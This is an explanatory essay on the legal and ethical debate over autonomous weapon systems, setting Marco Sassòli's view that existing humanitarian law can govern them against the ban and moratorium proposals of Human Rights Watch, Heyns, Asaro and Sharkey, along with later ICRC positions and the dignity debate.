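# Marco Sassòli and the Campaign to Ban Autonomous Weapons

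## What did Sassòli and his opponents each propose?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Between 2012 and 2014, a fairly small group of lawyers, campaigners, philosophers and roboticists argued over what governments should do about such weapons, most of which nobody had yet built. Human Rights Watch, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey wanted a treaty to ban them. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, asked for a moratorium, a pause while states worked out the rules. In 2014 Marco Sassòli, professor of international law at the University of Geneva, instead proposed clarifying how existing law applies to the weapons, which he thought might one day improve respect for the laws of war.

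### The weapon and the rules

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, which is partly why the two sides disagreed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, used a broad one. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) counts any weapon that can "independently select and attack targets". By that definition, some were already in service, mostly fixed defences that shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Human Rights Watch called such defences "automatic" and left them outside its proposed ban. The ban would cover weapons with no human "in the loop" to give the command to fire, and weapons whose human supervisor has so little time or information that the supervision is nominal. Sassòli had in mind a machine that could work in an open, unstructured and changing environment, and he wrote that none existed, so the two sides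 were arguing mostly about future weapons.

The legal dispute is about four rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war. All four appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and at military objectives. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are *hors de combat*, out of the fight, and also protected.
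- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to make that estimate beforehand.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.
- **Article 36 review.** A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

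Both camps noticed a weakness in the review. Heyns (2013) pointed out in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that each state examines its own weapons in good faith and nobody can oblige it to disclose the result. Lawyers also still disagree about distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the rule and define the weapons too broadly.

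### The calls for a ban

Academics started the campaign. In September 2009, Asaro and Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Rob Sparrow. In a cautiously worded founding statement, they asked the international community to start discussing an arms control regime and to consider a prohibition on armed autonomous systems. Their request became firmer over the next few years.

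Asaro, who teaches at The New School in New York, argued in 2012 for an explicit treaty prohibition on principle. As Heyns describes the argument, IHL already implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force, and a death that results from a machine's decision is inherently arbitrary. Earlier arms control treaties had outlawed particular weapons for their effects, such as mines that harm soldiers and farmers alike. Asaro's ban would be unusual because it would outlaw a way of deciding to use force, regardless of the weapon.

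Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, objected on engineering grounds. He told the ICRC's experts that recognition software could pick out a tank in a desert or a ship at sea but was unreliable in cluttered surroundings, and that methods for judging whether a target was legitimate were "not even in the pipeline yet". Unlike Asaro's objection, Sharkey's depends on the state of the technology.

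The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, was among those making the same demand. Sophie Bobillier reproduces its March 2012 statement in a teaching case she prepared under Sassòli's supervision. The statement compares armed robots to landmines because both respond with automatic violence to a signal, such as the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor.

The fullest case for a ban came on 19 November 2012 with Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The two organisations asked all states for three things:

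1. to agree on a binding treaty that would forbid anyone to develop, produce or use "fully autonomous weapons";
2. to adopt national laws and policies with the same prohibition;
3. to start reviewing technologies and components that could lead to such weapons, from the very beginning of development.

They also asked roboticists to draw up a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons.

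Including development in the ban matters because it would stop the weapons before anyone could test whether they comply with the law. Human Rights Watch defended this on grounds of timing. Steve Goose, the director of its arms division, argued that the more countries invested in the technology, the harder it would be to persuade them to give it up. In a report that placed the weapons 20 to 30 years away, the organisation also firmly predicted that they would fail such a test. It held that they "would be incapable" of meeting the standards of IHL, would feel no compassion for their victims, and would make it easier for leaders to go to war. It also held that they would leave an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can be held responsible.

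### Heyns and the moratorium

Heyns was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His report of 9 April 2013 described the case for a blanket ban and the case that the technology could save lives, but adopted neither. He described the report as "a call for pause".

He made two main recommendations to the United Nations. First, the Human Rights Council should call on every state to declare its own moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for the weapons, until states had agreed on an international framework. The moratorium would cover at least testing, building, buying, transferring and deploying the weapons. Second, the High Commissioner for Human Rights should convene a high-level panel of experts in law, robotics, military operations, ethics and other fields. The panel would have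 a year to take stock of the technology, judge whether existing law was adequate, and propose the international framework.

Unlike the ban Human Rights Watch proposed, Heyns's moratorium would leave open whether to allow autonomous weapons. The framework that ended it could prohibit them, restrict them, or permit them under conditions. Each state would impose the moratorium on itself, without needing a treaty to begin. The moratorium would cover activities from testing onward, whereas the ban would also cover development. Heyns noted elsewhere in the report that respect for free scientific inquiry makes research hard to regulate.

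He wanted a pause because of a familiar problem in governing technology, which is that little may be known about a weapon's risks before it exists, and vested interests may block any control once it does. He was less certain about the law than Human Rights Watch. He could foresee autonomous weapons complying with IHL "under certain circumstances", especially alongside human soldiers, and he put the burden of proof on whoever wished to deploy them. But he also wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence could justify using one.

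Campaigners had asked for more than a moratorium, but they welcomed Heyns's proposal. In *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a synopsis dated 21 May 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch had helped to found, urged all countries to carry out his recommendations, including the moratorium. The moratorium would have appealed to the campaign because it had no expiry date, covered nearly everything short of research, and would keep the weapons out of arsenals while the campaign pressed for a treaty. The synopsis also made the report sound closer to the campaign's position than it was. Heyns had written that *if* the legal framework has to be reinforced, this must happen while it is still possible, but the campaign summarised him as finding that new international law was urgently needed.

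A moratorium is different enough from a ban that an opponent of a ban could support it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believed that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. In the same paper, he called an outright ban premature and probably unenforceable, but backed Heyns's moratorium as a way to make sure the technology met international standards before anyone deployed it.

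### Sassòli's answer

Sassòli cited all three of these proposals. His own view began with his experience of real armed conflicts, in which he had encountered many violations by human beings but never an atrocity by a robot, though he granted that no robots had been present. He wrote that his "first feeling is not skepticism, but hope for better respect of IHL". He argued that a robot does not hate, tire or fear for its life, and can hold its fire until the last moment, whereas people often kill to avoid being killed. He also thought it more realistic to expect lawful conduct from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on a battlefield.

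The thesis he built on this is narrower than the hope. According to Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, autonomous weapon systems may have advantages for respect of IHL if three conditions are one day met:

1. The weapons can perceive the information they need in order to comply with IHL.
2. They can apply IHL to that information.
3. People can ensure that the weapons will not do what their creators did not want them to do.

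Sassòli considered perception the main technical challenge. The third condition is stricter than it appears, because he holds that IHL addresses only human beings. Humans must therefore remain responsible for what the weapon does, so they must always be able to predict it. A learning system whose behaviour surprised its makers would fail this condition, however accurate it was.

Behind the conditions stands a legal premise, that targeting decisions require no subjective value judgement of a kind a machine could not make. His opponents reject it. Even granting the premise, Sassòli listed matters on which agreement was needed before such weapons could be used with respect for IHL:

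- the accountability of those who produce and program the weapons;
- a way to keep the weapon constantly updated on military advantage, without which it can neither identify a military objective nor apply proportionality;
- parameters for comparing its performance with that of human beings carrying out attacks;
- a new understanding of which precautions count as "feasible" when a machine executes the attack.

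Sassòli's argument is not an endorsement of deployment. If its conditions are never met, his thesis still holds, and the weapons remain unlawful wherever they cannot comply with the rules. He and Human Rights Watch could both be right, since Human Rights Watch predicts in its report that the machines will fail, while Sassòli explains in his article what would follow if they succeeded. They disagree about what to do while the outcome is unknown. Human Rights Watch would ban development, and Sassòli would allow it and work on the law in the meantime.

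### Geneva, March 2014

Sharkey, Sassòli, Heyns and Asaro all spoke at an expert meeting that the ICRC held in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014, and their positions are easiest to compare in their summaries, which the ICRC later published. Government experts from 21 states attended, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom, along with 13 individual experts. Goose represented Human Rights Watch. The ICRC wanted the meeting to inform states before they opened their own talks on the subject that May under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty.

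On the first day, Sharkey said that compliance with IHL could not be guaranteed for the foreseeable future and that a person should be in charge of targeting decisions. He found it unacceptable for a program to choose the target and give a human only a limited time to veto the attack or, worse, no role at all.

Sassòli, though known as an opponent of the campaign, said on the second afternoon that it might be wise to limit autonomous weapons until there was evidence of revolutionary technical progress. He would confine them to high-intensity conflicts against declared hostile forces, in situations that call for no proportionality assessment, and the weapon would first have to be able to sense who was surrendering or otherwise *hors de combat*. These limits would rule out their use in most of the wars being fought at the time, which leaves him closer to Sharkey in practice than in theory.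 Sharkey allowed that closely supervised defences against incoming shells and missiles may be acceptable, but his exception, unlike Sassòli's, does not cover attacks on people.

Heyns spoke later that afternoon. He attributed the case for a ban to others and assumed that the weapons are not illegal as such. He now asked for a duty on all states to ensure "meaningful human control" over each attack, though he expected the content of that phrase to be contested. He also differed from Sassòli on the standard for the weapons. Sassòli would ask, for each attack, whether the weapon is as good as an average soldier at respecting IHL. Heyns expected that machines would in practice have to meet a significantly higher standard than people.

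On the last morning Asaro asked whether a weapon could pass an Article 36 review, conform to existing IHL in some uses, and still be wrong to adopt. He thought it could, and concluded that the best option was to prohibit its use. Better sensors might in time settle much of the disagreement between Sharkey and Sassòli, but they would not resolve Asaro's objection.

| Who | Proposal | Main ground |
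|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic | Treaty and national laws to ban development, production and use | The weapons could not obey IHL, and no one would answer for the harm |
| Asaro | Treaty prohibition | A human must take each decision to kill |
| Sharkey | Prohibition, with humans in charge of targeting | Computers lack the necessary judgement and are unpredictable in war |
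| Heyns | 2013: national moratoria and a high-level panel; 2014: a duty of meaningful human control | Control may come too late once the weapons exist; accountability follows control |
| Sassòli | Clarify and apply existing IHL, with narrow use for the time being | The weapons might respect IHL better than soldiers do, if three conditions are met |

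## Can a machine obey the rules on choosing targets?

Human Rights Watch expected autonomous weapon systems to break the laws of war largely because it thought no machine could understand what a person intends. Fighters in recent wars have often worn no uniform, so soldiers have had to identify them by their conduct. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children near a soldier, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game and hold fire, while a machine might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. The organisation argued that better engineering would not help, because a machine would need emotions of its own to recognise them in others.

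Sassòli could answer that the law on targeting "depends on an objective assessment of facts", as he wrote in the summary of his talk that the ICRC published. Whether the woman is a fighter is then a question of fact, which the machine has to answer only as well as an average soldier would. He said only that he could not rule out machines doing this. Because a robot need not shoot to save itself, as he pointed out, it could also watch for a few more seconds and might see that the guns were toys. But extra time would not help a machine that cannot interpret what it sees, so this reply still depends on solving the problem that Human Rights Watch raised.

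Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, thought the problem mattered less. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), they pointed out that armed forces routinely attack targets beyond visual range without reading anyone's emotions, and that nobody seriously calls the weapons unlawful for that reason. They also recalled the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The case is good evidence that instruments can track an aircraft more accurately than people under stress, but weak evidence about a street full of people in civilian clothes, whose intentions no instrument measures.

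### Emotion as a check on killing

Human Rights Watch made a second argument from emotion, which does not rest on IHL. If a child points a gun at a robot, shooting the child might be lawful, but a human soldier in the same position might think of his or her own children and look for a way to capture or avoid the child. The organisation also feared that dictators would welcome robots that could never refuse to fire on the dictators' own people.

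Sassòli was more concerned about the harm that human feelings do. "Only human beings can be inhuman", he wrote, and only they can deliberately break the rules they have learned. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) made the related argument, against Human Rights Watch, that much of the law of armed conflict exists to restrain soldiers' fear, anger and vengeance.

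Sharkey had already mocked this kind of praise for robots. Gordon Johnson, a former Pentagon official, had told the *New York Times* that robots do not get hungry and are not afraid. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, replied that the same was true of a landmine and of his washing machine. A landmine feels no hatred, but it still kills whoever steps on it. Removing emotion would prevent crimes that soldiers commit out of rage or fear, but it would not stop a machine from misidentifying people. It would also make matters worse when an order was criminal, because the machine would carry it out. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm probably differs from war to war.

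### What Sharkey thought computers lacked

Sharkey's own case was mostly technical. He argued that robots lacked three things they would need in order to apply the rule of distinction:

- **Adequate sensors.** Cameras, infrared detectors and lasers might reveal that something was human, but little more. British teenagers, he noted, could beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.
- **A definition to work from.** A programmer has to write out a procedure in full, like a knitting pattern. The law offers nothing to copy, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.
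- **Common sense.** Even a machine that could tell uniforms from ordinary clothes would not understand what was going on around it.

His example was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, then checks a database of friendly radars and dives onto any radar that is not in it. The Harpy cannot distinguish an anti-aircraft station's radar from one on the roof of a school.

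The best-known attempt at a remedy was Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". This software would first check whether an attack broke a legal rule or the mission's orders, then weigh its military value against the likely harm to civilians. Sharkey objected that the governor relied entirely on information from systems that nobody had yet built. It could apply a rule about civilians only after another system had found them. Sassòli did not really disagree, since he considered perception the main technical challenge.

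Opponents of the weapons also worried about deception. Human Rights Watch quoted Armin Krishnan, who had written a book on killer robots, as saying that insurgents could easily trick the machines by concealing their weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher answered that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries to fool human attackers, and that outlawing any weapon that can be fooled this way would only encourage the practice. Their answer seems right as a point of law, but in practice a trick that fools one machine will probably fool every other machine with the same software, while soldiers are less likely to all fall for the same trick.

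Sharkey, whom Human Rights Watch also quoted, raised a related difficulty with testing, warning that a vast number of circumstances could arise at once in battle. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, asked how an Article 36 review could approve a machine if nobody could foresee how it would act in those circumstances. Sassòli answered with a strict standard, requiring the weapon to be predictable and able to report when it cannot lawfully carry out a particular attack, so that a human can take over. The machine would then have to recognise situations it cannot assess, which may be as hard as assessing them.

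### Asaro's reading of the law

Asaro thought the law requires human judgment in targeting, so even a machine that passed every test would not satisfy it. He cited the ICRC's guidance on when a civilian is directly taking part in hostilities and so becomes a lawful target. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to help one side against the other. Applying these criteria takes an understanding of tactics, causes and motives. Asaro thought combatants have a legal duty to deliberate about the lives an attack may take, and that a program that calculates the same answer has not deliberated. He compared targeting to a trial, where he would reject a computer as judge however few mistakes it made, because he believed defendants have a right to put their case to human reason.

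Sassòli agreed that IHL addresses only human beings. The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and he took these to be people. But he thought they could plan an attack from far away and long beforehand, as long as they set its parameters, made sure the robot complied with them, and gave it the information it needed. The dispute is therefore about whether one human decision can cover many later attacks, or whether each attack needs its own, as Asaro wanted.

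The text of Additional Protocol I does not clearly settle this, and Asaro acknowledged that its drafters had not envisioned a machine making such decisions. His position looks less firm in the summary of his 2014 talk, which the ICRC also published. There he called any killing without meaningful human control arbitrary, but said it "might be lawful under existing IHL". That is hard to reconcile with a requirement already implicit in the law. His argument therefore looks stronger as a case for a new treaty, which he also wanted, than as an interpretation of the existing one.

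### When the military advantage changes

Sassòli came closest to his opponents on proportionality. Sharkey split the rule into an easy problem, choosing and aiming a weapon so as to reduce civilian harm, and a hard one, deciding whether to strike at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, called "bugsplat". Sharkey wrote that with its help, a strike near a school with 200 children might kill fifty of them instead of all. Sassòli could imagine a robot estimating the risk to civilians if states agreed on objective formulas. He thought the military advantage was much harder for a machine to judge, because it depends on the commander's plans and on what both armies are doing elsewhere.

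An example adapted from Schmitt and Thurnher shows the difficulty. An army sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy an enemy command post in a town, and its staff expect the strike to kill five civilians. The war has just begun and the post directs a large force, so the commander judges that five deaths would not be excessive and sets the aircraft's limit at five. While the aircraft circles, waiting for a clear shot, the enemy's forces collapse and the post has almost nobody left to command. Destroying it would now gain so little that five deaths would be excessive. But the building and the people around it look the same from the air, so even an aircraft with perfect sensors would apply the outdated limit and carry out an unlawful attack.

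For this reason Sassòli wrote that such a machine "must be constantly updated about military operations and plans", unless the expected harm to civilians is absent or clearly negligible. He called this the most serious IHL argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous over considerable periods. Armed forces want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the link between a remote-controlled aircraft and its operator, but a weapon that needs constant updates also depends on a link. If that link failed, the aircraft in the example would have to hold its fire.

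Schmitt and Thurnher would have humans set a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target, either very low or adjustable during the mission. They suggested that one civilian for one enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Future software might raise the limit by itself, for instance if it found a concentration of tanks. For the immediate future, they expected humans to make the real decision and remain responsible for it, and they conceded that setting the threshold would be "a very subjective endeavour".

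That concession is awkward for Sassòli, who argued that the judgement should not be subjective. He acknowledged that several authors and military manuals describe it that way, but suspected they were recording an unfortunate reality. He wanted an agreed formula, with a list of the factors that count, for soldiers as well as machines, though he admitted that modelling every possible situation might be impossible. The older authorities that Human Rights Watch cites give him only partial support. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. That test requires more than a commander's private opinion, but it can't be reduced to a formula.

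Asaro would object to the aircraft even if the link never failed and the limit was always right, because the commander approved a number and nobody considered the actual attack when it came. To satisfy Asaro, an officer who heard of the enemy's collapse would have to review the planned strike and decide again whether to go ahead. A person would then be making the decision, so the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

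The duty to take feasible precautions adds further limits. Sassòli held that what is feasible depends on what the people using the machine could do, not on the options built into it. An army could not excuse a strike by saying that the robot had no way to check the target if its soldiers had one. Because an army must call off an attack that proves unlawful, he also inferred that the machine must notice changes in its surroundings as well as a human would. Schmitt and Thurnher stressed that an army must choose the means that least endanger civilians, so it must use a human-controlled weapon if that would do the same job with less civilian harm and without significant risk to the operator. They added that the machine will sometimes be safer for civilians, and that a ban would then leave the army free to use the more harmful weapon.

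### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt and Thurnher mainly accused Human Rights Watch of confusing whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are, with whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner with a rifle. Iraq's SCUD missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire at a city lawfully, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that, by the same reasoning, an army could lawfully send a machine that cannot recognise civilians at all against tanks in a remote desert, and a navy could launch one from its warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Either would have to confine the machine to that area, and arguably to a limited time. The same machine would be unlawful in itself if the army intended it for attacking people in cities.

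This seriously weakens the claim that IHL already forbids the whole class of weapons. The mother with her children and the command post in a town are examples of unlawful use. But the distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses is not an argument against a new treaty, because states can ban a weapon that has some lawful uses, as many did with anti-personnel mines. Supporters of a ban can also reply that armies might not keep the machines in the desert. Some participants at the ICRC meeting in 2014 doubted that anyone could ensure they stayed there. Anderson and colleagues thought the danger of misuse was no different from that of artillery or missiles, which nobody regards as inherently illegal.

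### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Much of what the two sides said about technology is now out of date. The ICRC reported in 2014 that autonomous robots could not operate outside simple environments. Sharkey thought it might take fifty years to achieve even limited visual discrimination in narrow settings. AI in general passed such forecasts long ago. Sharkey's knitting pattern comparison is also outdated, because current systems learn from examples and don't need a written definition of a civilian. This progress does not show that a weapon can reliably choose lawful targets in a war, when its sensors are damaged and an enemy is trying to deceive it.

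The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and since updated, reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. A human supervises almost all of the weapons in real time and can intervene. These findings do not show how often the weapons strike the right target, but they suggest that armed forces do not yet usually trust the weapons to tell civilians from fighters. Current use also resembles the narrow use that Sassòli recommended in 2014. These limits may not last, since the ICRC also reports growing interest in swarms, offensive weapons and a wider range of targets.

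Learning from examples also creates a legal problem. The ICRC holds that using a weapon amounts to firing blind if users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. It considers weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change their behaviour after activation. Sassòli, too, required that people be able to predict the weapon's conduct, so the technique that overcame Sharkey's second objection may make Sassòli's condition harder to meet.

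The ICRC now says that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require human judgement specific to the context. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to talk. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly who or what will trigger a strike, or when. So before activating the weapon, the commander must make sure that every strike it could make will be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints, and finds it hard to imagine using the weapons against people in realistic combat without risking serious violations.

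The ICRC agrees with Asaro that no one can reduce these judgements to a formula, but it also accepts Sassòli's view that a human can make them beforehand, which is why it can tolerate a weapon that attacks warships at sea. It is stricter than Schmitt and Thurnher about when a weapon is unlawful in itself. In deciding whether a weapon can be aimed at lawful targets, they would condemn it only if, given its intended use, there were no circumstances in which an army could use it discriminately. The ICRC asks whether the weapon can comply with the rules in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use.

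The 2025 article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* complains that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly. The complaint has some merit against the ICRC, whose definition includes mines and missile defences as well as far more sophisticated machines. But the ICRC's main concern would remain under a narrower definition, because a commander who does not know what a weapon will strike would still have to judge the attack in advance.

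## What is lost if no human decides to kill?

Even if an autonomous weapon system obeyed the rules on targeting at least as well as a soldier does, its opponents would still have two objections. One is that letting a machine choose whom to kill offends human dignity, even when the victim is an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed. The other is that if the machine killed the wrong person, there might be nobody to hold responsible for the death.

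### The argument from dignity

Heyns and Asaro gave two of the best-known versions of the dignity argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person keeps a right to dignity even when the laws of war allow others to kill him.
2. To respect that right, a human being must consider whether killing is warranted in the situation at hand.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks, no human being has considered this.
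4. Therefore an autonomous weapon that attacks a person violates his dignity, however accurate and lawful the attack is.

Heyns posed this as a question in his 2013 report calling for a moratorium, but he clearly thought a human should make the decision to kill, so that somebody has to "internalize" the loss of each life. As evidence that this matters, he pointed out that the leaders who made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations.

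In 2017 Heyns went beyond his earlier call for a pause. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he argued that states should not allow weapons that lack meaningful human control, even if they save lives. He relied on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which, unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, makes dignity a right of its own. He wrote that the machine's target becomes an object to be destroyed, with no hope of appealing to the enemy's humanity. As an example of that humanity, he cited Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down.

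Heyns compared autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty. Human rights lawyers widely condemn laws that impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because a judge should consider each case. Heyns thought people who program or activate an autonomous weapon make the same mistake, since they decide in advance and in the abstract who will die.

Asaro argued that an officer may delegate the authority to use force only to another responsible person, whom the officer must then supervise. A machine is not a responsible agent, so nobody can delegate that authority to it. Asaro also held that a killing is arbitrary if no human has judged it to be legitimate. Having a badly trained person approve a stream of targets on a screen would not satisfy Asaro.

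He also had a practical reply to those who think a ban would lead to more deaths. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he wrote, armies should use it to advise the soldier. Armies would keep much of the benefit this way, except where an enemy has jammed the link to the operator or an attack is too fast for anyone to consider the advice.

In the summary of his 2014 talk that the ICRC published, Sassòli said that most arguments of principle against autonomous weapons either rest on a misreading of IHL or fail when the weapons are compared with other ways of fighting. He did not say which arguments he meant, and he did not mention dignity.

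### Do armies already kill this way?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, made that comparison in detail in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He began by denying that the machine decides anything. He argued that it carries out rules people gave it, so the people who set the rules and activated the weapon have decided to kill.

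He then listed accepted weapons and tactics whose users do not consider each victim. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range once a helicopter has launched it. Artillery crews fire barrages at whole areas. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet know nothing about the individuals below. In "signature strikes", drone crews kill men because they fit a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing their names.

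Asaro had anticipated the point about artillery and answered that a human still makes the targeting decision and understands the weapon and its likely effect. Heller could say the same of an officer who activates an autonomous weapon. But that officer may not know where or when the weapon will strike, whereas an officer who orders a barrage knows where and when the shells will fall.

Heller's examples therefore seriously weaken the claim that each victim must receive individual thought, which armies have never consistently given, but they do less to weaken the claim that somebody must judge the situation close to the time of the attack. Heyns needs only the second claim, since he wrote that deliberation must enter somewhere in the decisions behind an attack, and not necessarily before "every individual release of force". But this makes dignity a matter of degree. A machine that an officer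 sends against one trench for the next five minutes may involve as much human thought as a barrage, while one that patrols a province for a month involves far less.

The death penalty comparison has a similar weakness. A condemned prisoner is helpless and a judge has time to think, whereas IHL allows a soldier to shoot an enemy who is asleep, without asking whether the death is necessary. Stigler's mercy was admirable, but the law did not require it. Heyns is right that a machine would remove the chance of such mercy, but he has not shown that the target had a right to it.

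### What would the target want?

Heller also asked whether the people under attack would care. Someone about to die from a missile cannot tell whether a human or a machine selected him. Some people might find it worse to be killed by a person who could have spared them. Heller expected many to prefer an accurate machine to a slow death from a badly aimed bullet. He had no survey to support this, but his opponents' evidence was weak too. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen had cited data from Yemen on people's fear of drones, but those drones had human pilots.

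The answer probably depends on who might be killed. A civilian has good reason to prefer the weapon that is less likely to hit him by mistake. An enemy soldier gains less from its accuracy because he is the intended target, and he loses whatever chance he had that a human would spare him.

Heyns accepted that his position might lead to more deaths. He replied that human rights law forbids torture even when torture would save lives, because the law protects a dignified life and not mere survival. The comparison is imperfect, since a ban on torture spares the victim the torture, but a ban on autonomous weapons would still let soldiers kill the person a machine would have killed. Heyns also wavered on how absolute the principle is. In 2013 he called it an overriding consideration, but in 2017 he described the choice partly as a judgement about "all the costs and benefits involved".

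Heller thought nobody could refute the view that a machine must never kill, whatever the consequences, because people either accept that premise or do not. He expected most people to reject it if the machines clearly killed fewer civilians.

The journal that published his article later ran replies by Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic and by Marta Bo. Heller quotes and answers them in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Schwarz and Renic doubted that programming a system beforehand is "really the same" as an "in-the-moment decision to kill". They stressed that a machine has no conception of the value of life, and thought that comparing soldiers and machines side by side added little to the moral debate. Bo called the comparison conceptually problematic and asked how anyone could make it without clear benchmarks for human decisions or statistics on soldiers'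 targeting errors.

Heller answered that his claim was conditional. He would accept an autonomous weapon only in situations where it follows IHL at least as well as soldiers do, and he would make the state that wants to use it prove this. He thought weapons might meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. He also asked Schwarz and Renic why killing by machines would make war more violent. That question partly misses their point, because they can hold that a victim is owed a human decision without predicting that human decisions would lead to fewer deaths. Bo's objection is harder for him to answer. If nobody has good figures for soldiers' mistakes, a state will struggle to prove that its machines make fewer. In 2014, Sassòli had already asked for agreed parameters for comparing machines with people.

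### What does dignity mean?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons also distrust the dignity argument. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield like Noel Sharkey, supported a ban in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) but advised campaigners not to rely exclusively on dignity.

Her main complaint was that the word has too many meanings. Writers variously use dignity to mean a worth that nobody can lose, a standing that humiliation can destroy, a right, or the reason people have rights at all. Philosophers also disagree about whether humanity as a whole can have dignity or only individuals can. Dieter Birnbacher, a philosopher whose criticisms she discusses, thinks only individuals can. He accepts that living under the threat of autonomous weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but the same is true of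 missiles and remotely piloted drones.

Amanda Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons offend dignity, but that they are not unique in this. Someone could argue that all war offends dignity, or that any weapon causing extreme suffering does. Autonomous weapons are a special case only for those who think the offence lies in being killed by a machine that does not understand the value of life. Sharkey found the technical case against the weapons more convincing, but it could weaken as machines improve. This is presumably why Heyns and Asaro wanted an argument that did not depend on it.

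### The public conscience

The two men also appealed to the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Under it, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. Heyns called it a binding rule and feared that taking humans out of the decision would take humanity out too. In his 2014 talk, Asaro treated the clause as a source for new law. He compared the unease about autonomous weapons to an older feeling that some wounds were needlessly cruel, which lawyers later turned into the rule against superfluous injury.

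Asaro admitted that what the public conscience holds is "an empirical question". He thought that if most people in the world feel it is wrong to be killed by a machine, this would be a strong basis for new regulation. In 2012 he had called moral apprehension about the weapons broad-based, but he was relying on his own dealings with the public. A proper survey would be better evidence, although the answers might well change if respondents were told that the machines would kill fewer civilians. Even a clear majority would mainly be a reason for states to write a new rule. If Sassòli is right that existing law already covers the weapons, the clause has less of a gap to fill.

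### Who answers for a mistake?

At the ICRC's meeting in 2014, Heyns spoke mainly about accountability. He granted that people always remain in what he called the "wider loop", since somebody has built, programmed, bought and activated the weapon, but he worried that each of them could say the machine did it.

- **The commander.** A conviction for a war crime requires a guilty mind. A commander who uses an approved weapon within its limits can hardly be expected to foresee what its makers did not. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but that doctrine covers only human subordinates.
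- **The programmers.** Each of them normally works on one part of the software, which may also have civilian uses.
- **The manufacturer.** It has a fuller view of the product, but courts have hardly tested product liability or corporate criminal responsibility for such machines. In his 2013 report Heyns added that victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.
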